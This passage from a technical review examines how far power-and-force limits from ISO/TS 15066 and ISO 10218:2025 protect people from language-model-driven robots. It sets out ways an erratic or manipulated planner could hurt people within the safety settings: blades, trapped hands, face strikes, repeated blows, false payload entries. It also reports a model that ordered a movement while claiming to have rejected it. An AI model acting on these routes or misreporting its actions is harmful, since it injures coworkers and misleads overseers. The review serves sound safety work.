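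The 255 kg Cybertech showed the sharpest contrast between the movable and fixed instruments. Without any skin, it struck the movable instrument at up to 0.6 m/s, and the force stayed below 280 N. The researchers considered it too dangerous to test against the fixed instrument without an active skin. Even with one, the force exceeded 500 N in one direction at speeds above 0.3 m/s, and one collision at 0.4 m/s shifted the supporting table. These results agree with the formula's prediction for a very heavy robot.

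The tests also showed that the formula can be too strict. For a trapped hand, it gives 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and 0.32 m/s for the iiwa with the 280 N limit, and 0.13 and 0.16 m/s with the 140 N limit. Svarny and colleagues report that robots could sometimes move at up to four times the prescribed speed and still respect the impact limit. In the trapped tests, the top speed was 0.5 m/s, about four times 0.13 but less than twice 0.26. The fourfold figure therefore seems to come from comparing a speed calculated for 140 N with peaks judged against 280 N. Whether that comparison is valid depends on how one reads ISO/TS 15066.

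### How one contact can pass and fail

The specification leaves open whether a brief blow to a trapped hand counts as transient or quasi-static. Kirschner and colleagues found five ways to assess such a contact:

- Treat the contact as transient and use the formula with ISO's 0.6 kg for the hand.
- Treat it as transient, but give the trapped hand an infinite mass.
- Do the same with the robot's pose-dependent mass.
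- Treat it as quasi-static, measure the force and apply the 140 N limit.
- Measure the force but apply the 280 N limit because the contact is short.

With ISO's hand mass, the four robots in the study could move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test those speeds because they expected the force to exceed their instrument's 500 N maximum. Treating the hand's mass as infinite reduced the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. The next table shows the peak forces measured at those lower speeds, at a central position in the workspace and at one 10 or 20 cm further out.

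| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Central position (N) | Outer position (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Three of the eight contacts pass at a limit of 280 N, one of them by only 1 N, and all eight fail at 140 N. For the Panda at its outer position, for example, the same measurement is comfortably within the 280 N limit but more than 60% above the 140 N limit.

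The formula also did worse than these figures suggest. It gives about 255 N at the published speeds, so even a measured force of 280 N would have been higher than predicted. The same calculation casts doubt on another finding, that the formula usually overestimates the force on a person's back. Kirschner and colleagues state a limit of 420 N for the back, but the speeds they list for three of the robots under the first reading correspond to only about 250 to 260 N. Five of the six measured forces were above that.

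Some instruments automatically apply the more lenient interpretation. According to Kirschner and colleagues, these instruments compare the first force peak with the transient limit and the later force with the quasi-static limit, whether or not the body part is trapped. An integrator who relies on the instrument's result therefore adopts that interpretation, perhaps without realising it.

To remove the ambiguity, Kirschner and colleagues proposed separate terms for how the force develops and for whether the body part can move away. The draft of ISO/PAS 5672 makes the same distinction, calling slow contact a push if the body part is free and a pinch if it is trapped, and fast contact an impact if it is free and a crush if it is trapped. A body part counts as free only if the nearest fixed obstacle is at least 500 mm away. The disputed case is a crush. According to Hartmann and colleagues'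 summary of the 2025 standard, contact still counts as transient only if the body part can recoil, which supports the stricter limit for a trapped hand.

### What a passed test certifies

A pass means that the simulated body areas received no more than the permitted force and pressure at the contact points the tester chose. It applies only to the robot tested, with the same tool, workpiece, program and safety settings. A small change may invalidate the result. Moving the contact point of the Techman arm by 20 cm lowered the peak force from 427 to 292 N. On the UR10e, connecting the skin to a different stop input raised the average reduction in force from 10 to 56%.

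Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to set up each contact point and around six trials to find the fastest permissible speed, for a total of 0.87 hours. At that rate, testing three contact points for two body areas takes 5.2 hours, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the robot's path. They conclude that even a minor change can require up to a working day of retesting, and that repeated testing makes flexible workspaces uneconomical. They propose making a map of measured forces for each robot so that the tester can start close to the right speed.

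An integrator can also test the worst case instead of every task. The test uses the highest speed the safety settings allow, the heaviest load, the smallest contact surface and the least favourable pose. If the robot passes, a gentler program with the same equipment should stay within the limits without a new test. This would suit a robot whose program changes often, but only if the integrator can list in advance everything it might pick up and every place where it might trap someone.

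## What commands a language-driven planner can send

To test the worst case in advance, an integrator has to know what the planner could command the robot to do, which depends on how the model's output reaches the motors. Two common designs leave different choices to the model.

### How a model's output reaches the motors

In one design, a language model writes a plan and carries it out by calling skills, which are small programs that engineers prepared beforehand, such as "grasp" or "move to position". *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes such a system for a humanoid robot at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute. Speech recognition software transcribes the operator's command for the language model. The model can then call tools that report the distance to the nearest person, the camera's state and the battery level, and tools that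 make the robot move its hands, walk or stop. Each movement tool accepts a speed as a percentage of the maximum. Conventional software calculates the joint movements.

A language-driven planner is too slow to react to a collision. With three commercial cloud models, the median time to handle a command was between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds when the model received the full conversation history. In the earlier example of a UR10e hitting a trapped hand, the force peaked after 22 milliseconds.

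In the other design, a vision-language-action model produces the movement itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a summary sheet for one such model, lists the model's inputs as text, camera images and the robot's position readings, and its output as "robot actions as numerical values". The model sends new values many times a second. In the kitchen simulations in *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the rate was about 20 commands a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. Even at that rate, the force on the trapped hand would peak before the next command.

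The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that learning-based methods mostly output target positions, forces or stiffness settings, which a conventional controller turns into motor torques. A planner that sends target positions therefore controls speed through their spacing. At 20 targets a second, a spacing of 5 cm amounts to 1 m/s.

A model can command a push by sending only a position target, without specifying a force. The survey points out that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2 N/mm, a target 7 cm beyond the surface of a trapped hand produces a push of about 140 N, which is ISO's limit for lasting pressure on the hand. A target 14 cm beyond the surface produces about 280 N.

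Some systems combine the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans a task lasting several minutes and a vision-language-action model that carries out each step. Developers can also declare low-level control interfaces for the reasoning model to use, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. The table compares what each basic design leaves to the model.

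| Choice | Model that calls prepared skills | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Object or tool | Anything the grasping skill accepts | Anything the gripper can hold |
| Target | A named place, or coordinates if the skill allows them | Any point within reach |
| Path | Usually left to the skill, but the model chooses the order of moves | Set by the model step by step |
| Speed | A request, if the skill has a speed setting | Set by the spacing of targets |
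| Repetition | Any number of calls, unless other software caps them | Continues as long as the model runs |

Engineers can narrow the left-hand column by writing skills that accept only certain objects, places and speeds. They lose most of that advantage if they include a general "move to position" skill with free coordinates and a free speed setting. Even restricted skills can combine into a harmful sequence. Picking up scissors, moving to a point above the bench and lowering the arm are ordinary actions, but the sequence is dangerous if someone's hand is below that point.

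### Errors and deliberate harm

An erratic planner may pick up the wrong object, misjudge a distance or repeat an action that should have ended. Such a mistake hurts someone if they happen to be in the wrong place. An adversarial planner sends commands chosen to hurt someone, because the person instructing it wants that or because someone else has gained influence over it. *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have induced robot planners to accept harmful instructions, including ones that lead to collisions with people.

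The difference matters for any argument based on probability. Let C be the set of commands that the robot will carry out, p(c) the chance that an erratic planner sends command c, and h(c) the harm that the command would cause. The expected harm per command is

Σ p(c) × h(c), summed over all commands in C

An adversarial planner with full knowledge of the scene can instead cause

max h(c), the largest value over all commands in C

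Making a dangerous command rarer reduces the first quantity but doesn't change the second as long as the command stays in C. The second falls only if the robot refuses the command or something limits the harm the command can do.

If one in 100,000 movements by an erratic planner would drive the gripper hard into someone's hand, and the robot makes 2,000 movements a day, the accident would happen about once in 50 days. The integrator could make it rarer by keeping people away for most of the shift. An adversarial planner, however, could wait until the camera showed a hand on the bench and then send that movement. Extra checks have the same weakness. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of dangerous commands together miss one in 10,000 when errors arise by chance, but an attacker looks for commands that both checks miss and may need only one.

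The maximum will often overstate the harm an attacker could cause, because a model that misjudges distances is also bad at hitting people on purpose. But a safety case for the adversarial planner cannot rely on the model's inaccuracy, since a better model may soon replace it.

The erratic planner's errors also cluster, which makes probabilities less reliable for it than the example suggests. In five identical sessions of 100 commands, Bajrami and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, broke safety rules 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 times. In one of Fan and colleagues' kitchen tasks, taking an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke at least one safety criterion. An average over many tasks would badly underestimate the risk for a robot that did only that task.

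### Tests of planners' decisions

Most evaluations give a model scenes that contain a hazard and count how often it handles them badly. The resulting failure rates apply only to hazardous situations, so they don't show how often a planner would fail in everyday use.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 language models written planning tasks with hidden dangers. In one example, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Either a table or a drawer would meet the goal, but leaving the knife on the table is dangerous. A program, rather than another language model, checked each plan against formal rules. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan in 0.4% of cases but produced a dangerous one in more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best,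 but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. The dangers included breaches of privacy and social norms as well as physical harm, so the figures are not injury rates.

Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, planning skill and awareness of danger were largely separate. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger, workable or not, stayed between 38 and 57%. The share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of these two shares. If half of all plans avoid danger, raising the share of workable plans from 20 to 99% therefore raises the share that are workable and dangerous from 10 to about 50%. A more competent planner is then more dangerous to work beside unless its awareness of danger also improves.

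Language models are better at recognising unsafe single actions than at planning long tasks safely. In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), the best models recognised more than 90% of unsafe single actions. When planning long household tasks, Gemini 3 Pro completed 78% safely and none of the others reached 65%.

Bajrami and colleagues tested whether a model obeys a numerical speed cap, which is closer to power and force limiting. They instructed the models to keep the robot at or below 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within one metre, and to stop it when a person was within half a metre. They ran four models, all older or small, through 40 text-based sessions of 100 commands each.

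With the full conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules in 500 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 4, GPT-4o-mini broke 19, and a small open model broke 156. In one case, the operator asked for 50% speed while a person stood 0.6 metres away. GPT-4o-mini ordered the movement at that speed but wrote that it had rejected the command. Gemini usually refused to move when it should have slowed down, which is safe but makes the robot less useful. In an early run, it called the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its answer, and the researchers then limited every model to 20 calls per command.

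Even the perfect score is weak evidence, because with no failures in 500 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an operator who gave such commands every six seconds would cause three or four violations an hour, while performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that conventional software should enforce fixed rules such as speed caps, and that language models should handle matters that are hard to reduce to a number, such as not handing over a tool blade-first.

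Newer models also cause harm when they control a robot arm. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, four on 92 simulated tasks and five on 13 tasks with a physical arm. Some tasks were harmful from the outset, and others became dangerous partway through, such as when a hand entered the basket where the robot was about to put a knife. People judged the outcomes, counting both actual damage and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

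| Model | Harmful simulated runs | Harmful physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

Each physical task was run only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the failures are more informative. GPT-6 Luna collided with people in the simulation, and the researchers left it out of the main physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary ones. Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the tabletop. Part of the harm from these two models came from unsteady motion, so a planner that understands an instruction can still hit someone.

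The physical robot was often too cautious when people were present. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely completed either of the two tasks that involved moving a blade around someone's hand or handing one over. In similar simulated scenes, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined. Simulated tests may therefore not accurately predict how a planner behaves around real people, though a planner's tendency to hesitate does not protect against someone who is trying to overcome it.

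Models that output movements directly may have no trained way of refusing. Yin and colleagues edited images of real robot scenes to add dangers such as a knife beside a hand, and ran 13 models on them without moving a robot. They counted any output above a tiny threshold as unsafe. One model, WoG, output a movement in 98.9% of the hazardous test scenes, and in 9.7% after the researchers trained it to stay still in such scenes. The test measures refusal, so a model that commanded the arm to move away from the person would also have failed.

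### Contact force under a faulty planner

None of these results gives the force on a person, though Fan and colleagues come closest. They ran 24 vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked up to eight safety criteria in each run. They set a contact force ceiling of 200 N, taken from ISO/TS 15066 as a stand-in. Other criteria included tilting a held object and pushing a nearby one by more than 5 mm.

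The 15 tabletop models that completed more than 90% of their tasks still broke a criterion in 18 to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke one. Forces above the ceiling typically lasted one control step on the tabletop and four in the kitchen, or at most about 200 milliseconds. That is short enough to count as transient contact if the body part can recoil.

The simulated scenes contained no people, and nobody was misdirecting the models. The 200 N ceiling is also a poor guide to pain. A steady force of that size exceeds ISO's quasi-static limit for 10 of the 12 body regions, but in a brief blow to a free body part it exceeds the limit only for the head. Fan and colleagues caution that the simulator smooths out short impacts and that its force values are partly artefacts. In a small trial with a real arm, they judged from video that 4 of the 26 successful runs were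 unsafe.

We found no measurements of the force a robot exerts on a person, dummy or hand simulator when its planner is faulty or misdirected. The collision tests that measured force used ordinary robot programs. Any estimate of the force under such a planner therefore has to combine the commands the planner could send with forces measured or calculated for the same speeds, poses and tools.

### What developers advise about low-level control

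In its summary sheet for the On-Device 2 model, Google DeepMind recommends several layers of safety: a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers to handle collision-free motion, balance and force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. When it announced its first Gemini Robotics models, the company listed limits on contact force among the classic safety measures and wrote that its reasoning model "can be interfaced" with controllers of that kind. This leaves the robot's builder to supply the force limit.

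Some safety features still depend on the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes triggering low-level safety systems "when needed". Parada writes that the newest reasoning model can notice a person nearby and call a safety tool to stop the robot, and describes this as a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. ISO also requires the function that stops the robot to meet a stated level of reliability. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A stop that the model must call is useful against many ordinary mistakes, but it fails if the model doesn't see the person or has been manipulated into harming them.

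Results from the company's own benchmark support the layered approach. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke constraints, including limits on force and reach, in at least 30% of cases when they had to reason about a particular robot's limits, physics and images together. The benchmark's own paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), treats the reliability levels of ISO 13849-1 as a goal that AI systems could meet once such gaps close.

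### Misuse and security in ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218:2025 deals with bad commands in two places, one of which is the risk assessment, which covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hartmann and colleagues list foreseeable misuse as a new element in the scope of Part 1 and think it tightens the requirements for design and risk assessment. The concept fits human shortcuts well, such as reaching past a moving arm to free a jammed part.

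An erratic planner fits too, though less neatly, because its mistakes are not misuse by a person. After the evaluations above, an integrator could hardly claim that a wrong object or an excessive speed request was unforeseeable. In practice, though, a risk assessor who can list a dozen ways workers might misuse a machine could not list every combination of object, path and speed that a planner with free coordinates can produce.

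Deliberate harm falls mainly under the new security requirements. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition added requirements on cybersecurity and protection against unauthorised access to networked robots, and that the information for users must now also cover cybersecurity and software management. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from before the edition was published, two specialists at KEBA, an automation supplier, warned that attacks also threaten small and medium-sized manufacturers. One doubted that such firms could keep up security maintenance on their own, though KEBA sells products that would help them.

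Access control protects well against an outsider who connects to the robot and changes its settings, but less well against a misdirected planner, because the planner is authorised to send commands. Someone who misleads the planner may never touch the robot's controller, and every command may arrive through the proper channel in the correct format. Security measures can restrict who may instruct the planner, but its commands can still be harmful.

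Power and force limiting still bounds the harm from a bad planner only if the planner cannot alter the safety settings. An integrator has to ensure this, for example by running the planner on a separate computer that can request movements but has no access to the safety configuration. This assumption becomes less safe as planners gain wider powers. Zhu and colleagues describe research systems in which software agents refine their own control policies or the systems they run on. The restriction also has to cover values that look like ordinary task data. If a skill lets the planner enter the weight of the gripper's load, and the safety system uses that figure to estimate outside forces, a false weight can shift the point at which the robot detects a person.

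## What the limits assume about tools, trapping and targets

If an integrator has locked the safety settings, the planner can only request movements, and the arm stays within its speed, force and power settings. But the integrator chose those settings for a known surface, load and pose, and for a known body part that was assumed to be either free to recoil or trapped. The safety system does not measure most of these conditions. A planner that picks up a different object or reaches for a different place changes the contact while staying within every setting.

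The calculations below use the bare Panda arm from the collision model. The limits allow it to strike a free hand at up to 1.39 m/s and a trapped hand at up to 0.22 m/s.

### Blades, edges and other carried objects

An arm carrying a screwdriver can move at the same speed as one carrying a sponge, and its joint sensors can register the same force, but the screwdriver concentrates that force on a smaller area of skin. ISO's pressure limits for the hand and fingers range from 190 to 300 N/cm² in slow contact. An edge 2 cm long and half a millimetre wide has an area of 0.1 cm², so these limits allow it to press with only 19 to 30 N. The limits are twice as high for a strike, which allows 38 to 60 N.

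The force limit for a blow to the hand is 280 N, which would produce an average pressure of 2,800 N/cm² through that edge. That is more than seven times what ISO allows in a blow to the back of the hand. To stay within the pressure limit for the back of the hand, the Panda would have to slow from 1.39 to 0.19 m/s if the hand is free, and from 0.22 to 0.03 m/s if it is trapped.

Slowing down would still not make the edge acceptable, because ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp contact at all. Behrens and colleagues cite a proposal that classes shapes with an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. Smaller areas presumably count too, which would include the flat 5 mm end of a workpiece from earlier examples. A real blade is much narrower. If the 2 cm edge were 0.05 mm wide, the pressure limit would allow a force of about 2 N, the weight of a large apple.

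ISO's pressure limits may already be too high for contact areas close to 0.5 cm². Using their smallest plunger, which had a contact area of 0.49 cm², Lucas and colleagues found that pain just above the elbow began at an average of 20 N. ISO's pressure limit there would allow about 108 N over the same area.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested what happens when a robot stabs or cuts soft material. In *Soft-tissue injury in robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2010) presented what they believed were the first such robotics experiments on biological tissue. The robot was a 14 kg arm designed for physical contact with people, according to Beciri (2010) in *Are robots with knives around humans a good idea*. They fitted it with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*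 reports that they tested it on silicone, a dead pig's leg and the study leader's arm, and that the damage showed a robot could cause lethal injuries.

*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) gave a longer account. In one test, the robot drove the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside a silicone block at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for collaborative robots. The robot did not react to the collision, and the knife sank 35 mm into the silicone at a contact force of 220 N. Silicone only approximates flesh, so the depth may be different in a person. But a force monitor set to 280 N would not have reacted, and the speed was less than a fifth of what the collision model allows against a free hand.

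A blunt impact ends too quickly for a robot to soften it, but a stab takes longer. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s needs at least 140 milliseconds to travel 35 mm, which is long enough for a good controller to detect the contact and stop. Haddadin and colleagues tested countermeasures and found that they reduced injury. They thought that blunt blows at up to 2 m/s posed very limited risk to a body part that was free to move, even without countermeasures, but warned that a stab can kill, depending on the organs beneath.

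Collision detection alone cannot make a blade safe, because the blade meets little resistance at first. In the earlier tests, the KUKA iiwa's torque limit corresponded to a push of 20 N half a metre from a joint's axis. That is about the maximum force allowed for the 0.1 cm² edge on the back of the hand, so a sharper edge may already have broken the skin by the time the arm reacts.

Objects can also cause harm that no speed, force or power setting covers. A 3 kg part dropped from one metre lands at about 4.4 m/s with 29 joules of energy, over five times the Panda's kinetic energy at 1.39 m/s. A robot can also pour boiling water over someone's hand while moving very slowly and without touching the hand.

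An integrator can avoid much of this by fitting a gripper that holds only the intended parts, such as jaws shaped to one housing, and by keeping blades out of the robot's reach. A general-purpose suction cup is less restrictive than it looks, since it can lift sharp-edged sheet metal. The integrator can also keep a list of tested tools and separately check that the gripper holds one of them. The check should not rely on the planner's description of the object, which may be false. It also has to allow for damage, because a mug that passed the test can break.

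Both measures reduce the versatility that makes a language-driven planner attractive. The alternative is a controller that adapts to whatever surface is likely to touch someone. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes an early design of this kind, a motion supervisor that sets speed limits from the arm's effective mass, its velocity and the geometry at possible points of impact, but it works only if the shape of the carried object is known. Zanella and colleagues found no published controllers that actively manage the contact area during an interaction.

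### A hand against the table

If the planner sends the arm at the free-hand speed of 1.39 m/s towards a hand resting on a table, the model for trapped contact gives a peak force of

F = v × √(m_R × k) = 1.39 × √(5.545 × 75,000) ≈ 900 N

This is more than three times the 280 N limit for a blow to a free hand and more than six times the 140 N limit for lasting pressure. For a UR10e with an effective mass of 15 kg, the free-hand speed of 1.35 m/s would produce over 1,400 N.

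The calculation ignores braking by the controller. An arm that senses the contact and stops will press less hard, but it has very little time to react. In the model, the Panda's force passes 140 N after 1.4 milliseconds and 280 N after 2.7, and peaks after about 13.5. An arm that stopped dead 5 milliseconds after first contact would already be pressing with about 490 N. The model also leaves out two effects that would raise the force. The motors may keep pushing, and a hand pressed against a table probably stiffens as it is compressed, whereas the model assumes constant stiffness through 12 mm of compression.

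A force of 900 N does not necessarily injure a hand. The 928 N blow that Behrens and Elkmann filmed caused only moderate pain, but it came from a broad surface and the pendulum bounced off. A force of 900 N applied through a 1 cm² corner would produce an average pressure of 900 N/cm². The outcome therefore depends heavily on the surface, which the planner may also have chosen.

Behrens and Elkmann read ISO/TS 15066 as ruling out fast contact with a trapped body part because the risk of injury is high. If the robot runs a fixed program, an integrator can comply by arranging the cell so that the arm never moves quickly towards a surface where someone might rest a hand. But a planner that chooses its own coordinates can send the arm towards the table at any speed the settings allow. It can also create a trap that did not exist during the assessment, for example by setting a heavy crate down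 beside someone's forearm. The gripper can trap a finger even when the arm is still, so the jaws need a force limit of their own.

One solution is a restricted zone around fixed surfaces in which the safety system enforces the lower speed. The zone could be about 500 mm deep, which is the clearance that the draft of ISO/PAS 5672 requires for a free body part. On an ordinary workbench, such a zone would cover most of the robot's work. It would also miss the crate, because the integrator would have drawn the zone before the planner moved anything.

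Enforcing the trapped-contact speed everywhere is simpler. Zanella and colleagues point out that a speed low enough for a trapped body part is also low enough for one that can move. At 0.22 m/s, a 60 cm reach takes the Panda almost 3 seconds instead of less than half a second. The arm must also stop pushing after contact.

### Payload and pose

The arm's effective mass changes whenever the planner has it pick something up or move to a different pose. Under ISO's rule, a 3 kg workpiece raises the Panda's effective mass from 5.545 to 8.545 kg. A nearly singular pose, such as one with the arm almost straight, can raise it much further.

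The table shows what the collision model predicts if the speed limit stays at the value calculated for the bare arm. The 20 kg in the last row is an illustrative value for a pose near a singularity. The predictions assume that the chest is free to move.

| Effective mass | Free hand at 1.39 m/s (limit 280 N) | Chest at 0.80 m/s (limit 280 N) | Trapped hand at 0.22 m/s (limit 140 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
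| 5.545 kg, bare arm | 280 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| 8.545 kg, with a 3 kg load | 285 N | 337 N | 174 N |
| 20 kg, near-singular pose | 290 N | 463 N | 266 N |

In the model, a heavier load or an awkward pose hardly matters when the arm hits a free hand at 1.39 m/s, because the hand's low effective mass caps the force at about 295 N. There is no such cap for a trapped hand, and the cap for the chest is too high to be useful because the chest's effective mass is 40 kg.

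Pose also changes how hard the arm can press before it detects a person. If the line of force passes only 2 cm from a joint's axis, the force must reach 500 N to hit the iiwa's torque limit at that joint. In a pose where the force has little leverage on any joint, the arm can squeeze a person hard even at a permitted speed.

The integrator can set the speed limit by assuming the robot always carries the heaviest object its gripper can lift. With a 3 kg maximum, this lowers the Panda's speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.22 to 0.17 m/s, a modest reduction that protects people even if the planner misjudges an object's weight. The limit is reliable only if something physical enforces the maximum payload, such as a gripper too weak to lift more.

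Pose is harder to bound in this way because the effective mass has no upper limit near a singular pose. The integrator can instead use safety-rated limits on joint angles or the workspace to keep the arm away from such poses, then test the worst remaining pose. Zanella and colleagues favour calculating the effective mass for the actual pose and direction of contact, but they note that an unknown load makes the calculation uncertain. The calculation also requires a reliable estimate of where the person is.

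### The part of the body

A speed chosen for hands can be several times too fast for other parts of the body. The next table gives the peak force the model predicts when the Panda strikes different body parts that are free to move, at the two speeds calculated for a hand.

| Body region | Limit for a blow (N) | Force at 1.39 m/s (N) | Force at 0.22 m/s (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 280 | 280 | 44 |
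| Neck | 300 | 309 | 48 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 307 | 48 |
| Chest | 280 | 485 | 76 |
| Lower legs | 260 | 773 | 121 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 843 | 132 |
| Face | 65 | 596 | 93 |

At the free-hand speed, the force on the face is nine times the limit. Even at the much lower speed for a trapped hand, 0.22 m/s, the force exceeds the face limit by more than 40%. If the face were against a wall, the force at that speed would be about 140 N, more than double the limit. The neck seems almost as safe as the hand only because ISO's disputed force limit for it is so high.

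ISO's table of 29 body points also leaves out some vulnerable places, including the eyes, and Behrens and colleagues stress that the points cover only a small part of the body. A contact force below 65 N could meet the limit for the face and still damage an eye, particularly if the object is narrow.

In a conventional application, the integrator works out which body parts could be in the arm's path. A robot that moves workpieces across a low bench will mostly hit hands and forearms. Behrens and Elkmann read the specification as not currently allowing blows to the head and neck, so the layout has to keep the arm away from both. A planner that can choose any point within reach could raise the tool to head height. It could also move the tool at a low height while someone's head is within reach because they have bent down to pick up a dropped screw.

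Limiting the tool's height deals with the first case but not the second. If the robot cannot detect which body part it might hit, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the limits for the most sensitive region, usually the face. For the bare Panda, the speed limit is then 0.15 m/s if the face can move and 0.10 m/s if it is trapped. They calculate that an arm could move more than ten times faster if it could determine its exact effective mass and detect that any contact would be with a less sensitive region that was free to recoil. Most industrial set-ups lack the sensors for this, partly because the technology is immature and partly because smaller firms prefer simpler systems.

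If a camera-based system raises the speed whenever it sees no face nearby, the safety of the application depends on that system. An integrator who expects hostile commands would have to keep the system separate from the planner and make it as reliable as a safety function. A fixed speed of 0.10 m/s avoids both requirements, but a 60 cm reach then takes 6 seconds.

### Repeated and lasting contact

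Everything so far concerns a single contact. A planner can also repeat a movement for as long as it runs, or command the arm to keep pressing, and the experiments behind the limits provide little evidence about repeated or sustained contact.

In the pendulum tests, Behrens and colleagues struck the same spot about every 5 seconds. Outside the head, a series had at most about 25 blows and ended at the first one that hurt. They cite earlier studies that found no clear evidence that closely spaced loads change a person's pain threshold. This supports the accuracy of the thresholds, but it does not show what happens when every blow is at the limit. A robot whose planner is stuck repeating a 1.5-second movement could deliver 2,400 blows an hour.

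The injury pilot did not test blows in quick succession, because the researchers waited more than seven days between them. The estimate that injury begins at about three times the pain limit is based on tests like this, so it applies to a single blow to rested tissue. It is unknown whether 50 blows at the limit would bruise an arm.

The slow-pressing tests also did not measure the effects of lasting painful pressure. Subjects released the load at the first slight pain, so they endured a painful load for little more than their reaction time. Behrens et al. and Lucas et al. both then waited at least 45 seconds before pressing again.

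The force of a pinch stays constant once the robot has stopped. ISO's quasi-static limits do not depend on how long the contact lasts, so they allow 140 N on the chest for ten minutes as well as for one second. That force, about the weight of a 14 kg object, could make breathing tiring and would frighten anyone who could not get free.

Zanella and colleagues warn that prolonged or repeated loading can strain tissues, joints and muscles, or cause overuse injuries, and that existing standards do not address this. They are writing about ordinary cooperation, such as a person and a robot carrying a part together, but a planner trying to cause harm could exploit the same gap by prolonging or repeating loads that stay below every limit.

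The most direct protection against repeated contact is a stop that only a person, and not the planner, can reset. ISO 10218:2025 includes an interlock against unintended restarts, so the integrator can have any detected contact stop the task until someone has checked what happened. Contacts too light to be detected would still go uncounted.

A stop can make lasting pressure worse if the brakes hold the arm in place, as the UR10e's emergency stop did in the skin tests. The arm should therefore back away after a contact, or at least let the trapped person push it off when it has no power. Neither measure sets a limit on the number or duration of contacts, which would require new tests on people.

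### Searching for dangerous commands

An integrator who has to consider every object, pose and target will overlook some combinations. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) automated part of this work for conventional robot cells by placing a simulated worker in a model of the cell and having it learn which actions would get it hurt.

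The worker could combine six ways of walking with six postures of the upper body, which gave 36 possible actions. Each attempt consisted of eight actions lasting 200 milliseconds each, so there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. At each step, the program also checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around or behind a barrier. It defined an unsafe state as

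d = 0 and F_coll > F_max

Here d is the distance between the worker and the robot, F_coll is the collision force from ISO's formula, and F_max is the limit for the body region in contact.

The program could not try every sequence, so it used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branches briefly and returns to the most promising ones. The program rewarded the worker for reaching an unsafe state. If an attempt ended without reaching an unsafe state, the program gave a penalty, which was smaller the closer the worker had come to a dangerous collision.

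Huck and colleagues tested the method on six simulated cells, each with a deliberate safety flaw designed by people outside the project. In ten runs per cell, with up to 320 attempts per run, the tree search found the flaw in 59 of the 60 runs. A random search found it in 53 and needed more attempts on average in every cell. The tree search missed once because it had converged on a high-scoring collision that did not exceed the limit.

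Two of the flaws involved conditions discussed above. In one cell, the robot slowed when a worker approached, which made contact with the arms and upper body acceptable, but the worker could lean over the table, where the robot could still hit the head too hard. In another, the speed limit was set without accounting for the payload, so the force became too high when the robot picked up a heavy workpiece. The tree search found both flaws in all ten runs, taking an average of 83 attempts for the head and 25 for the workpiece.

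A similar search could look for dangerous planner commands instead of dangerous human behaviour, though several parts of the set-up would have to change. Huck and colleagues suggest that their approach could help with components that are hard to inspect, such as neural networks, because it treats the cell as a black box.

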